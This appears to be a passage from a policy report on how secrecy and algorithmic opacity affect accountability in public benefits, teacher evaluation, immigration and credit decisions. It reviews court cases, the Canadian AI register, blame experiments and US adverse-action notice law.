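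After losing in court over the secrecy of one assessment tool, Idaho chose another whose publisher did not allow Medicaid recipients to see the manual. The state asked the court to approve the ban, arguing that releasing the manual too freely might lead the publisher to end its contract with the company that carried out the assessments (US District Court for the District of Idaho, *Memorandum Decision and Order*, 2023). The judge refused. ACLU of Idaho quotes her as saying that a complete ban "defies logic". Lutz (2023), in *Federal judge makes ruling on Idaho Medicaid lawsuit*, reports that she told the parties to plan for conditional disclosure in budget appeals. The state tried again to change her mind and failed, according to ACLU of Idaho's *Medicaid holds online update on assessment tool* (2025).

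This looks bad for Idaho, which by 2023 had spent a decade in court over hidden calculations. It is weaker evidence that the state wanted secrecy for its own sake. Twenty states and the District of Columbia used the same assessment, so Idaho may have just bought the standard product.

Arkansas had a similar dispute. In 2016 it replaced nurses' judgements about how many hours of home care a person needed with an algorithm that sorted people into groups, each with a set number of hours. Many people lost hours, and the nurses who visited them could not explain the cuts. The amputee whose assessor recorded no foot problems was in this programme. Disclosure and ordinary checking during the litigation were enough to reveal that the software mishandled cerebral palsy. In 2018 a state judge struck down the rule that introduced the algorithm because the agency had not given the public proper notice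 of it. The judge did not need to decide whether the algorithm was any good.

### Houston's teacher scores

The Houston school district rated teachers with EVAAS, a SAS Institute program that estimates how much each teacher contributed to pupils' progress in tests, but the district did not know how the scores were calculated. It adopted the system in 2012 and soon announced a goal of dismissing 85 per cent of the teachers it rated ineffective, according to Courthouse News. *Audrey Amrein Beardsley Reviews the Court Decision Slamming VAM* (Ravitch, 2017) quotes the judge's finding that SAS treated its algorithms as trade secrets and would not reveal them to the district or the teachers.

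The US District Court for the Southern District of Texas' *Amended Summary Judgment Opinion* (2017) calls this secrecy "understandable" but finds it in tension with due process. If a wrong entry or a programming error lowered a teacher's score, she could not find out. The judge let the teachers' due-process claim proceed, and both sides then settled, so no court gave a final judgment. The teachers' union, the AFT, says the district agreed to restrict its use of the scores and paid $237,000 towards legal fees and expenses. SAS, which had decided to keep the algorithms secret, was not a defendant.

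EVAAS may well be technically opaque to some degree, since the judge described "many layers of calculations". But even if the formula had been very simple, the district could not have explained it, because SAS had not explained it to the district. The district had exposed teachers to dismissal based on numbers it could not check.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

A learned model did play a part when the Dutch tax authority, which also pays childcare benefits, wrongly treated tens of thousands of parents as fraudsters. From 2013 the authority used a model trained on past applications to score new ones for risk, and staff examined those with the highest scores. Amnesty International reported in 2021 that these staff received no information about why the model had flagged an application. They began each case knowing only that something was supposedly wrong with it. It is hard to tell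 whether the authority could have given them reasons.

Much of the injustice had causes other than the model's opacity. The model considered whether an applicant held Dutch nationality. The Dutch Data Protection Authority ruled this unlawful and discriminatory without having to trace anyone's score, because people had put nationality on a readable list of indicators. The tax authority also demanded back a whole year's benefit for small mistakes, such as a parent failing to pay part of their own contribution. This came from a harsh reading of the law, which the highest administrative court upheld for years. Parents who asked for their files sometimes received pages of blacked-out text.

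In December 2020, a parliamentary committee criticised ministers, officials, parliament and judges in its report, *Unprecedented Injustice*. The cabinet resigned the next month, and the data protection authority later fined the tax authority €2.75 million. Resignation is about as severe as political consequences get, although the prime minister, Mark Rutte, went on to lead the next government.

### Trade secrets, contracts and public-records law

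When an agency buys software, the vendor may keep the method secret, as SAS did, or share it on condition that the agency does not pass it on. If an applicant later asks how the agency reached its decision, the agency can truthfully reply that it does not know or may not say. But the agency signed the contract, and it could have made disclosure a condition of the purchase. Foryciarz and colleagues cite a Council of Europe recommendation that public authorities should not buy AI systems from companies whose secrecy would obstruct a human-rights assessment.

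A journalist or campaigner might then turn to freedom-of-information law, which gives the public a right to see government records, with some exemptions. Texas exempts trade secrets, as well as commercial information whose release would cause substantial competitive harm. In a 2017 ruling on an unrelated matter, the Texas Attorney General explained that a trade secret can be any formula, pattern or compilation of information that gives a business an advantage over competitors who lack it. A scoring formula easily fits that description. Both exemptions, as the ruling states them, depend on the company's competitive position, not on whether a dismissed teacher needs the formula.

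Agencies have used commercial exemptions to withhold more than formulas. The European Union funded iBorderCtrl, a project to develop an automated lie detector for borders. Foryciarz and colleagues report that when a member of the European Parliament requested documents about it, the authorities withheld even the ethics assessment as commercial information. Governments also have exemptions to protect themselves. In Australia, officials could keep a paper confidential because it was a cabinet document, and the Robodebt royal commission recommended ending that justification, according to The Standard's *Dozens of findings after inquiry into robodebt scheme*.

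A person also has to know that a system exists before she can ask for its records. Rieke, Bogen and Robinson, in *Public Scrutiny of Automated Decisions*, found that governments often do not make this clear, and that most transparency laws have worrying loopholes. Requesters can sue, as one group has over records of Medicare's pilot, but a person whose care budget has just fallen is unlikely to have the money and time for a lawsuit.

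Companies defend secrecy partly by saying it protects their investment. A vice-president of Houghton Mifflin Harcourt, which published the Idaho booklet, told the court that copying would cause the company substantial economic loss. That is a fair reason to keep the booklet from rival publishers, but a poor one for preventing a disabled man from showing a hearing officer the page on which an assessor added up his score wrongly. The judge thought the state could protect the publisher by disclosing only the relevant pages, under an order restricting their use. The European Union's highest court has faced the same conflict over trade secrets in credit scoring.

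The other common defence is that people who know the criteria will game them. The publisher's executive also raised this, calling it "teaching to the test". The argument is strongest when people can change an answer without changing what it is meant to measure and the agency can't check. Someone in Idaho could exaggerate how much help he needs with dressing, but the assessor also speaks to his family and examines his medical records. Knowing Robodebt's method would have helped hardly anyone to cheat, since the income figures came from the tax office.

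The argument for secrecy is strongest for fraud detection, where a published list of warning signs tells a fraudster what to avoid. Foryciarz and colleagues reply that a system open to gaming is often badly designed and arbitrary. That seems hasty, because even an accurate sign of fraud stops working once fraudsters know about it. But a tax authority could withhold its current warning signs from the public and still show them to a regulator. It could also tell a parent whose benefit it has frozen what it thinks is wrong with her application.

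### What Canada published

Canada has tried to disclose more without waiting for lawsuits. In November 2025 the federal government released its first register of AI systems. *Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) analysed all 409 entries. The register covers 42 of more than 200 federal departments and agencies. Each entry has fields for the system's purpose, users, developer, data sources and results. About 86 per cent of the systems are for government employees, and many of these systems summarise documents or answer staff questions.

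The entries contain much less about how people use the systems. Few explain how staff learn to interpret an output or recognise a failure. Nearly a quarter do not specify the data involved. One border-agency tool, which flags high-risk travellers and goods, draws on 28 banks of personal information, more than any other system on the register. Its entry includes almost nothing about what officers do with a flag. Someone stopped at the border could learn from the register that the tool exists, but not how to challenge its output.

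Das and colleagues studied the register's text, so they cannot say how well departments supervise these systems in practice. Their counts of empty fields are straightforward, but their claim that the register creates an appearance of accountability is an interpretation. They chose not to measure how consistently different researchers would code the entries.

Das and colleagues also found no system named Chinook on the register. Immigration officers have used this tool since 2018 to condense visa applications into simplified views, and lawyers have complained that it encourages generic refusals. The researchers do not know whether the government excluded it or listed it under another description. The immigration department maintains that Chinook is a Microsoft Excel tool and not AI. If that is why it is missing, a register that used the same definition of AI could also have left out Idaho's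 spreadsheet and Robodebt's averaging.

The same department disclosed more about a separate system for temporary visa applications. It published an assessment of the system's likely impact and a peer review by the National Research Council. *Is This Not Enough?* (Das, Tamura and colleagues, 2026) compares these documents with what applicants wrote online. The system sorts applications by complexity and automatically finds some applicants eligible. It cannot refuse anyone, and an officer makes every final decision. The model is a decision tree, and the peer reviewers praised its transparency but recommended experimenting with more complex models, including neural networks. The department kept the tree because it was easier to explain.

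The model therefore has almost no technical opacity, yet applicants could learn little about how the department judged them. The impact assessment has 65 questions about risk, only nine of which invite a long written answer. It gives little detail on which features the model uses or how the department defines the tiers of complexity. According to the assessment, the department documented its tests for bias and its checks on data quality, but it did not publish many of these documents.

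Applicants turned to Reddit, where Das and colleagues collected about 3,200 posts from five forums on Canadian immigration and used software to group them by topic. Roughly 5 per cent concerned temporary visas. People listed their savings, property and family ties and asked strangers whether these were enough. One said Canada had refused a friend a transit visa for insufficient funds, although he had reported C$1,500 for a layover of about four hours. Others shared their waiting times to estimate when they might hear, or asked whether an American visa would speed up the process.

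A small, self-selected set of Reddit posts cannot represent applicants in general. The comparison also cannot show that the model confused anybody. Only officers refuse applications, so people guessing at the reasons for a refusal were guessing about an officer's reasoning, much as the Idaho participants had to guess what "health and safety" meant.

The posts do count against the argument that secrecy prevents gaming. Forum members advised one another to show evidence of property and to avoid any hint that they might want to settle in Canada. People still tailored their applications, but because the department disclosed little, they relied on rumours. Das and colleagues warn that this may lead to misrepresentation and give officers more to check.

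### How much a complex model adds

Secrecy accounts for most of the opacity in these cases. Robodebt and the Idaho spreadsheet used only arithmetic, and Canada's visa model is a decision tree that an expert can read. In Houston, nobody outside SAS could tell how complex the method was. Only the Dutch model may have added much technical opacity, and even there a regulator could identify the use of nationality without understanding individual scores.

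Courts and inquiries do not see a representative sample of automated systems, however. Lawyers prefer cases they can win, and a judge can easily grasp an averaging error or a $24 million typing mistake. Someone harmed by a complex model may never find an error to sue over. Rieke and colleagues found that much of the most successful scrutiny of automated systems had been fairly non-technical, but this may be partly because such scrutiny succeeds against systems with non-technical faults. Agencies that explain themselves willingly are also less likely to end up in court, so the cases probably exaggerate how secretive agencies are as well as how simple their software is. Most of the systems in these cases also date from the 2010s, whereas language processing and generative AI are now the capabilities that departments report most often on the Canadian register.

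One way around the problem is to ask how a case would have gone with a different model. If Idaho had used 400 decision trees instead of a spreadsheet, the court could still have found that the department threw away most of its records, never tested the tool and left its standard for appeals undefined, and could still have ordered the state to produce the scoring booklet.

But the lawsuit began with notices that did not tell people why their budgets had fallen. A state that uses a spreadsheet can comply with an order to explain by printing the lines that changed and the dollar amount attached to each. If Idaho had used a model with 400 trees, it would have had the same trouble as the bank in the earlier example, and someone whose budget fell would have had to rely on an approximate explanation or challenge the accuracy of the whole tool.

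## Do people blame and challenge an institution less when a machine decides?

Someone whose care budget has fallen can blame the state without understanding the calculation. Nissenbaum's idea of the computer as scapegoat implies that people will blame the state less readily once they hear that a computer made the decision. Psychologists and economists have since tested versions of this idea, mostly with invented companies or small sums of money. Some asked onlookers to judge a harmful decision. Others studied whether decision-makers hand the work to a machine, or decline to learn how it works, to feel or look less guilty.

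### Outrage and punishment

Bigman, Wilson and colleagues ran eight studies of how people react to biased hiring, reported in *Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage than Human Discrimination*. They recruited 3,978 people and analysed the answers of the 3,569 who passed attention checks. They expected a biased algorithm to anger people less than a biased recruiter would, because people would be slower to suspect an algorithm of disliking women. The algorithm could also have angered people more, because it can turn down thousands of applicants where one recruiter turns down hundreds.

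In the second study, 770 Americans read about AeonTech, a fictional software company that hired almost no women as engineers although many had applied. An outside audit had traced the problem to the first stage of hiring, which rated each application from one to five stars. Some participants read that a human-resources specialist gave the ratings, and the others read that a self-learning algorithm did. In both versions, women systematically got lower ratings than men.

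Participants then rated their anger, outrage and disgust at the discrimination from 0 to 100. The average was 73 for the specialist and 61 for the algorithm. The gap, 12.3 points before rounding, was 0.42 times the standard deviation of 29.2 points, which measures how widely individual answers spread. This ratio is called Cohen's d. If the answers followed bell curves, a random reader of the specialist's story would be angrier than a random reader of the algorithm's story about 62 times in 100, compared with 50 if the two stories had the same effect. Bigman and colleagues call this gap the "algorithmic outrage deficit".

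They think it arises because people respond to a prejudiced motive as well as to the harm. Participants rated the specialist's prejudice at 75 and the algorithm's at 59, and no significant gap in outrage remained after the researchers adjusted for these ratings. Because this was only a correlation, they varied what people knew about the programmers in the sixth study. Using an algorithm evidently did little to reduce outrage when people thought its makers were sexist. On a seven-point scale, outrage averaged 5.85 when a man had discriminated and 5.83 when the algorithm came from a firm known for its hostility to women. It fell to 4.96 when the algorithm came from a firm that women had founded and that paid both sexes equally.

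The researchers acknowledge that participants may simply have disliked the sexist firm. Their seventh study avoided this problem by leaving out the programmers and describing an algorithm as either humanlike or a tool. People saw more prejudice in the humanlike version (60 compared with 46), but their outrage was about 52 in both cases. Motive is probably part of the explanation, but people may also trust or forgive a humanlike machine more readily, which would reduce their outrage.

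The size of the effect is somewhat uncertain. In the second and sixth studies, the first batch of participants showed no significant difference between the human and the algorithm. The researchers then recruited more people, which can increase the risk of a false positive, although they registered the decision publicly and the results survived a statistical correction. They also ran five replications covering race, age and gender discrimination. The values of d ranged from 0.26 to 0.80, and the smallest came from by far the largest sample, 1,503 people chosen to resemble the British population. For that reason, 0.26 is perhaps the best single estimate of how much the public's reaction changes.

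*Hiding Behind Machines* (Feier, Gogoll and Uhl, 2022) used money instead of ratings, which cost participants nothing to give. Each person in the laboratory had five minutes to solve ten picture puzzles, then chose whether their own performance or an agent's would determine another participant's pay. For some, the agent was another person in the experiment. For others, it was an algorithm that the researchers had programmed to make mistakes as often as the people in that session. Participants saw the algorithm's record before choosing. The person whose pay was at stake could then raise or cut the chooser's earnings.

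When the agent did well, choosers were treated the same whether they had relied on a person or a machine. When it did badly, those who had relied on a machine were treated significantly better. The two kinds of agent were equally good at the puzzles, so it is hard to explain the gap by saying the machine was the more sensible choice. The researchers suggest that people may see a machine's failure as further outside the chooser's control. Unlike in the AeonTech stories, the people handing out the punishment in this experiment had themselves lost money.

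### Blame for the company, and for the person in charge

People can be less outraged by an act of discrimination when an algorithm is responsible and still judge the employer just as harshly. In their third study, Bigman and colleagues measured outrage at AeonTech itself, before and after telling participants about the bias. Many people already disliked the use of an algorithm, so outrage at the company started at 24 with the algorithm and 11 with the specialist. News of the discrimination added about 41 points with the algorithm and 49 with the specialist, bringing the totals to 64 and 60, which is not a significant difference. The researchers emphasise the smaller increase, but a company that ends up facing as much anger as one that used a specialist has gained no protection from its algorithm.

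The fourth study was more favourable to companies that use algorithms. Participants compared two discriminating firms side by side and judged the one that used an algorithm a little less harshly, scoring it 54 compared with 60 on questions about blame, punishment and anger. They also gave a firm less credit for gender equality when an algorithm had produced it. Seeing both firms together may have drawn attention to the difference between them, and most people who hear about a real scandal have no such comparison to make.

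The researchers also surveyed 155 staff at five Norwegian technology companies. They were less outraged when an algorithm discriminated than when a man did (d = 0.34), and the gap was widest among those who said they knew the most about AI. Ignorance of the technology therefore does not seem to cause the outrage deficit. But whether an algorithm or a man had discriminated made no significant difference to how strongly staff thought the company should apologise, audit itself and try to hire more women. Those demands are closer to accountability than outrage is, although a sample this small could easily miss a modest effect.

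The clearest sign of protection came in the last study. The researchers told 225 men in the United States and Canada that rejected women were suing AeonTech for intentional discrimination. Participants rated the company's liability at 49 when the algorithm had given the ratings and 67 when the specialist had (d = 0.61). But they had also read that such a claim requires proof of discriminatory intent. A juror could reasonably see a biased algorithm as weaker evidence of intent than a prejudiced recruiter, so part of the protection may come from the legal rule rather than from leniency towards machines. American employment law also allows claims based on discriminatory effects, which require no proof of motive, but the researchers did not ask about those.

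A named official has the final say in many public decisions. Legal scholars have worried that when a decision turns out badly, a judge who followed a risk score can blame the score, and a judge who overrode it will get extra blame. Ozer, Waggoner and Kennedy (2024), in *The Paradox of Algorithms and Blame on Public Decision-makers*, tested both predictions. In their scenario, a judge grants probation to a repeat drunk driver, who then kills a pedestrian in another drunken crash. In some versions the judge decides alone. In others the judge follows or rejects advice from an algorithm, a probation officer or both.

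Neither prediction held up in two samples representative of the American population, with 2,765 people in total. Judges received more blame when an algorithm advised them than when they decided alone, by about 9 per cent of the scale if they followed the advice and about 6 per cent if they overrode it. People also blamed the algorithm, but they did not blame the judge less as a result. These effects were small, with d between 0.16 and 0.28 across the different kinds of advice, and the likelihood of voting for the judge did not change. There was also no significant difference between advice from software and advice from the probation officer, the comparison closest to the one between machine and human in the AeonTech studies.

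Ozer and colleagues ran a second experiment on a new representative sample and found no significant difference in average blame between a judge who had the algorithm's advice and one who did not. The results suggest why the predicted reduction in blame does not appear. Some respondents blamed a judge more for agreeing with the algorithm because they thought the judge had neglected the duty to use independent judgement. Those who blamed a judge more for overriding the algorithm were mainly people who trust experts, and most respondents did not trust experts enough for this to affect the average.

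The judge's case differs from the others in two ways that could explain the conflicting results. The story gives no hint of prejudice, so there is no bad motive for the software to remove. The judge also still makes the decision, whereas the algorithm at AeonTech replaces the specialist and the chooser in the puzzle experiment gives up control of the outcome. People may be blamed less when they hand a decision over to software, but not when they only take its advice. If so, the officials Elish describes, who sign decisions they barely control, would get no reduction in blame. But the evidence on this point is mixed, because Feier and colleagues cite earlier work in which observers placed less blame on people who monitored an AI than on people who worked without one.

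Blame can also shift within an organisation. Krass writes in *Adding AI to the Org Chart* that a surprising number of organisations have given their AI agents names and places on the staff chart. BCG's *Why You Shouldn’t Treat AI Agents Like Employees* (2026) reports a study of more than 1,200 managers, who found 18 per cent fewer errors when the AI was described as an employee. Individual accountability for errors fell by 9 percentage points, and the accountability managers attributed to the AI rose by 8 points. These figures come from a consultancy's brief summary, but they suggest that a firm can weaken its staff's sense of responsibility just by calling its software an employee.

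### Do people delegate in order to avoid blame?

If delegating to a machine reduces punishment, decision-makers have a motive to do it. The participants in the puzzle experiment benefited from this effect but apparently did not seek it. They were not significantly more likely to delegate to the algorithm than to another person, and seemed to choose whichever option would do best for the recipient.

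Ozer and colleagues describe a study by Albright of real bail decisions in Kentucky, in which a lenient recommendation from an algorithm made a lenient decision about 50 per cent more likely in marginal cases. Albright suggests that judges expect less blame for a wrong decision if the algorithm recommended it. The public's reaction to the drunk-driving story implies that such judges are mistaken, but their expectation can still change how they decide. However, it is hard to tell from bail records why a judge followed a recommendation. The judge might have found it informative, or shown automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence contradicts it.

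An experiment with ChatGPT shows more directly what happens when people can hide that they have delegated a decision. For *Generative AI Triggers Welfare-Reducing Decisions in Humans*, Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues (2024) recruited 3,552 people online, 2,905 of whom played economic games in pairs. In one, the ultimatum game, a player proposes how to split a sum of money, and the other either accepts or leaves both with nothing. Some participants could let ChatGPT decide for them. In one version, their partner could respond differently depending on whether the person or ChatGPT had decided. In the other, the partner could not tell which had decided.

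Participants delegated to ChatGPT 38 per cent of the time when their partners could tell and 42 per cent of the time when their partners could not, a small but statistically reliable difference (d of about 0.14). The researchers suggest that people avoided open delegation because they expected their partners to treat them worse. Partners did make lower offers and show less trust when they knew that ChatGPT was deciding, even though a person would still receive the money. This lowered expected earnings by 6 per cent. When delegation was hidden, partners treated participants about as well as they treated a known human, although they suspected that others were using the AI.

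Concealment therefore protected the delegator, and slightly more people delegated when their delegation was hidden. However, Dvorak and colleagues hid the use of ChatGPT, and nobody in either version could see how it worked. The nearest real case is an agency that does not tell applicants that software took part in a decision, rather than a bank that admits using a model but will not explain it. The partners were also not judging a harmful decision, so their lower offers show a dislike of dealing with a machine rather than blame for using one.

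### Loan officers who skip the explanation

Some people prefer not to find out how a machine reached its recommendation, even when they can. Chan (2026), in *Preference for Explainable AI*, tested this with online participants who acted as loan officers for a private American lender. Their choices could affect real borrowers, because the lender would carry out a random selection of their decisions, with loans of $10,000. In the main task, as described in the Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Explanations on Mute*, each participant considered two unemployed borrowers. An AI had classified one as low risk and the other as high risk. The participant could follow the AI and favour the low-risk borrower, or override it and treat the two alike.

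Participants could usually choose whether to see an explanation of the AI's assessment, and some could also choose whether to see the assessment itself. About 80 per cent wanted the assessment, but only about 45 per cent wanted the explanation.

The economist Alex Chan, who designed the experiment, also varied how he paid people. Some got a bonus whatever the borrowers did, and others got one only if the loan was repaid. Altiorem's *Preference for explainable AI*, an outside summary of the paper, lists these bonuses as 50 cents and $1. People whose bonus depended on repayment had a reason to favour the safer borrower, whatever the reason for the AI's rating. They were more likely than the other group to seek the prediction and less likely to seek the explanation. In a condition that drew attention to checking the AI for fairness, they were about 10 percentage points more likely to skip it.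 Altiorem puts the gap at 8.8 points.

Chan interprets this as willful ignorance. An officer who learns that the AI marks down women or non-White borrowers has to choose between her bonus and her sense of fairness. If she does not look at the explanation, she can follow the AI, keep the bonus and still think of herself as fair. Altiorem reports that when explanations showed that race and gender had raised a borrower's risk score, participants were 7.4 percentage points more likely to move towards treating borrowers equally. It calls this a 40.6 per cent increase, and the two figures together imply a rise from about 18 to about 26 per cent.

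People might also skip an explanation for more ordinary reasons, and the design deals with several of them. Reading an explanation takes the same effort whichever bonus a person has. People with a stake in repayment might have cared less about information of any kind, but they were keener than the others to see the prediction. They might also have trusted the AI's accuracy so much that an explanation seemed pointless, but Altiorem reports that the results stayed the same after Chan accounted for participants' beliefs about accuracy.

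*Preference for Explainable AI Experiment*, Chan's (2025) preregistered plan, describes a control in which the borrowers differed by whether their phone numbers were odd or even, instead of by race and gender. Everything else stayed the same, but an explanation could no longer reveal anything shameful. The Harvard Business School AI Institute reports that the gap between the two pay groups almost vanished in this version. The gap also shrank when Chan presented the explanations as purely financial. Neither change should have mattered much if people had been avoiding complexity or wasted time.

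These controls are good evidence that participants were avoiding moral discomfort, but they don't show what kind. An officer may want to protect her self-image, or she may fear that the explanation will persuade her to give up the bonus. More than half of participants declined the explanation overall, and the gap between the groups was about 10 points, so the pay effect leaves most of the refusals unexplained.

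Chan's second experiment suggests a reason unrelated to conscience. Participants judged a loan that an AI had labelled high risk, possibly because the borrower had a two-year gap in employment. They stated how much they would pay for an explanation of whether the gap was the cause. Chan then told them, for free, that the borrower had spent those two years studying full time for a professional certificate.

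This should have made the explanation more valuable. If the gap had caused the label, a participant who knew about the certificate could discount the AI's warning, and if something else had caused it, the warning would stand. But the amount people would pay fell by 25.6 per cent. It rose, by 23.7 per cent, only when Chan walked them through the reasoning. Loan officers who have information about an applicant that the model lacks may therefore pass up the explanation they need to use that information.

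The main experiment also included observers, who could cut another participant's bonus at a small cost to themselves. The registered plan distinguished between decision-makers who knew that the AI took account of race, those who did not know, and those who declined the chance to find out. Altiorem reports that observers imposed penalties worth 13.3 per cent of earnings on participants with a stake in repayment who had accepted biased recommendations. Penalties were 51 per cent higher for those who had chosen not to learn whether race and gender mattered. Choosing ignorance may ease an officer's conscience, but others punish her more if they find out. In a real bank they may never find out, because outsiders rarely know which explanations an officer could have opened but did not.

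The participants were online volunteers with about a dollar at stake, whereas a professional lender has training, colleagues and a legal department, which could reduce the avoidance or make it easier to hide. The participants' ignorance was voluntary. The AI's workings were simple enough to describe and were not a trade secret, and they could have learned about the bias by asking to see the explanation. A bank could therefore publish an explanation of every score and still have staff who prefer not to read them.

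### Opaque systems compared with transparent ones

Most of these experiments compare a machine with a person, so they are better evidence about automation than about opacity. The algorithm at AeonTech is unusually transparent in one respect, because an audit has already found the bias and its source. The people who read about the judge also knew what the algorithm had recommended. An applicant turned down by a real employer normally knows none of this, and may not realise there is anything to be outraged about.

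The study of the programmers comes nearest to testing secrecy, because one group of participants learned nothing about who had built the algorithm. Their outrage averaged 5.52, compared with 5.83 among those who heard about the sexist firm and 4.96 among those who heard about the egalitarian one. A company would therefore face less outrage if it kept quiet about a discreditable supplier or named a respectable one. If people react in the same way to facts about how a model works, secrecy protects institutions that have something to hide, while other institutions lose some goodwill by it.

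A direct test of opacity would have to keep the algorithm and the harm the same and change only whether people could find out how the algorithm reached its result. The findings are hard to predict. People might blame a company less because they could not identify what it had done wrong, or more because they suspected a cover-up.

It also matters whose reactions researchers measure. Bigman and colleagues mostly studied people whom the discrimination would not harm, and one of their results suggests that those at risk may be less forgiving of an algorithm. In the British sample, men were clearly less outraged when an algorithm discriminated against women than when a person did. Among women, who would have to bring the complaint in such a case, the reduction was smaller and fell just short of statistical significance. The researchers had not planned this comparison, so it needs repeating.

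Events outside the laboratory can also contradict the idea that machines dampen anger. Feier and colleagues recount that after a self-driving car killed Elaine Herzberg in Arizona in 2018, people there attacked other self-driving cars and harassed passengers who had no connection with her death. Because software was driving the car that killed her, people may have had no suitable person to blame.

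An appeal differs from an angry rating or an attack on a passing car because it takes time and the person who makes it usually has money or care at stake. The disabled people in Idaho sued over a spreadsheet because their budgets had fallen, and they would have had the same reason to sue if an official had made the cuts by hand. Appeal rates in health insurance measure this kind of behaviour directly, but they are hard to interpret as a measure of blame. A low rate could mean that patients accept the decisions, do not know they can appeal, or cannot tell what to dispute.

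## Can a lender refuse credit without being able to say why?

In the United States, a bank can keep the workings of its credit model secret, but it would break the law if it cited only trade secrecy when a refused applicant asked why. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) of 1974 prohibits lenders from discriminating by race, sex, age and several other characteristics. Since Congress amended it in 1976, it has also entitled people to reasons when a lender refuses them credit or worsens the terms of an existing account. The lender must either state the reasons in a letter, called an adverse action notice, or tell the applicant how to request them.

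Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Advanced Topics in Adverse Action Notices Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act* quotes the amendment's legislative history, which says people would benefit from knowing if they were refused credit because of short residence in an area, a recent change of job or too much existing debt. An applicant who knows the reason can correct a mistake in her file, or apply again when her circumstances improve. A lender that has to write down its reasons should also find it harder to discriminate unnoticed.

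### What counts as a reason

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the main federal regulator of consumer credit, implements the Act through rules called Regulation B. A lender must give the specific and principal reasons for a refusal, and those reasons must accurately describe the factors it considered or scored. The bureau publishes a sample form with a checklist of common reasons. According to the CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023), a lender may not tick the closest reason if the real one is missing from the list.

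The circular gives some examples. If a model turns a woman down because of her profession, "insufficient projected income" would probably not satisfy the law, even if the lender believes her profession predicts her income. A lender that cuts a customer's limit because of where he shops would probably have to name the type of shop, since "purchasing history" is too vague. In a similar case in 2008, the Federal Trade Commission accused the card company CompuCredit of limiting people's credit because they had used their cards at places such as pawn shops and night clubs.

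But a lender only has to name the factor, not explain how or why it counted against the applicant. Under the official commentary on Regulation B, the CFPB's *Supplement I to Part 1002* (2014), a notice may say "length of residence" without adding that the residence was too short. The commentary sets no fixed number of reasons but says that listing more than four is unlikely to help the applicant.

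A separate law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, requires a lender that relied on a credit score to disclose the score and the key factors that lowered it, generally no more than four. This disclosure does not replace the statement of reasons under ECOA, because the lender may have refused the applicant for something the credit score does not measure.

### Reasons from a points-based score

Many lenders add up points for each part of an application and refuse anyone whose total is too low. Suppose a lender scores three factors and requires 145 points out of 200. The factors include card utilisation, which is the share of her card limits that an applicant is using, and recent enquiries, which are the checks lenders made when she applied for other credit. One applicant scores 90, so the lender refuses her.

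| Factor | Her points | Maximum | Average of all applicants | Points below maximum | Points below average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Card utilisation | 40 | 100 | 50 | 60 | 10 |
| Length of credit history | 20 | 60 | 55 | 40 | 35 |
| Recent enquiries | 30 | 40 | 35 | 10 | 5 |

The main reason depends on whether her points are compared with the maximum or the average, and both calculations are correct. Compared with the maximum, she lost the most points on card utilisation, where she was 60 short. Compared with the average, she fell furthest behind other applicants on the length of her credit history, by 35 points.

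Regulation B's commentary describes two acceptable methods but does not require either. A lender can compare the applicant with the average for all applicants, as in the table, or with the average for those whose total was at or slightly above the pass mark. It can also use any other method whose results are substantially similar to those of either method. The commentary does not mention comparison with the maximum, so a lender can use that only if the results are similar enough.

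Even the two approved methods can disagree. Suppose applicants who only just passed averaged 70 points for utilisation, 45 for history and 33 for enquiries, a total of 148. The refused applicant scored 30 points below them on utilisation, 25 on history and 3 on enquiries. The main reason for her refusal is again utilisation, and comparing her with the maximum gives the same ranking as this approved method.

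The choice affects what she does next. She can pay down her cards in a few months, but only time will lengthen her credit history. She needs 55 more points, and lowering her utilisation could add up to 60, while a longer history could add only 40. Paying down her cards is therefore her best route to a loan, yet the all-applicants method ranks utilisation a distant second. With only three factors, the lender would probably list both, but if there were 30 factors and room for four reasons, a different method could leave the most useful reason off the notice.

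### Why learned models leave more choice

In a simple points-based score, a short credit history lowers the total by the same number of points whatever else is in the application. To explain a refusal, the lender only has to choose what to compare the applicant with. Both approved methods rely on this fixed scoring, because they compare the applicant's score on each factor with an average score on that factor. A model with 400 trees doesn't produce a score for each factor, so the lender has to construct one.

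A learned model might estimate a 5 per cent chance of default for someone with low card balances and a long credit history. High balances alone raise the estimate to 6 per cent, as does a short history alone, but the two together raise it to 20 per cent. If the lender refuses anyone above 10 per cent, it will refuse an applicant with both problems, but it is unclear how much her balances contributed. Counting the balances first attributes 1 percentage point of the increase to them and 14 to the short history, while counting the history first reverses those figures.

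A popular solution, Shapley values, averages each factor's contribution over every possible order of the factors, which gives each one 7.5 points here. This is a reasonable convention, but the model itself does not make it the right one. It also hides the fact that fixing either problem would have been enough, which the applicant would like to know.

The lender must also choose whether to group overlapping variables when it ranks the reasons for a refusal. Suppose a model's 12 measures of card debt each added 1 percentage point to an applicant's risk, and its single measure of recent enquiries added 3. Enquiries come first if the lender ranks all 13 measures separately, but card debt comes first, with 12 points, if the lender groups the card debt measures together.

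Two honest lenders with the same model could therefore send the same person different reasons. A dishonest lender could try several methods and choose the one that produced the least embarrassing notice, and only someone with access to its records would find out. Staff may not look closely at the explanations either, since people in Chan's loan experiment were more likely to skip an explanation when they had a bonus at stake. Lenders can still comply with the law, but these problems make "principal reason" less definite than Congress probably assumed in 1976.

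### Complexity as an excuse

The CFPB first addressed complex models directly in *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022). It concluded that lenders must give specific reasons for refusing someone even if their algorithms prevent them from accurately identifying those reasons. A lender therefore cannot lawfully use technology to refuse people if it does not understand that technology well enough to give reasons. In its 2023 circular, the bureau added that the reasons must also be specific and accurate when the model draws on data that applicants would not expect, such as their shopping habits.

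On 12 May 2025 the bureau withdrew both circulars along with 65 other guidance documents. It gave three reasons in its Federal Register notice (2025): it now wants to issue guidance only where doing so is necessary and reduces the cost of compliance, it is cutting back its enforcement, and nobody had good grounds for relying on documents that were never binding. The bureau also claimed that its guidance had often gone beyond the law, but it did not say this about either circular. The National Consumer Law Center (NCLC), an advocacy group, observes in its library entry for the CFPB's *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025) that in the notice the bureau did not question the content of any of the documents.

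The withdrawal did not change a lender's duty, because that duty comes from the statute and Regulation B. The circulars only explained it, and the 2023 circular stated that it imposed no requirements of its own. NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* confirms that the bureau did not change the section on adverse action notices when it rewrote other parts of the regulation in 2026.

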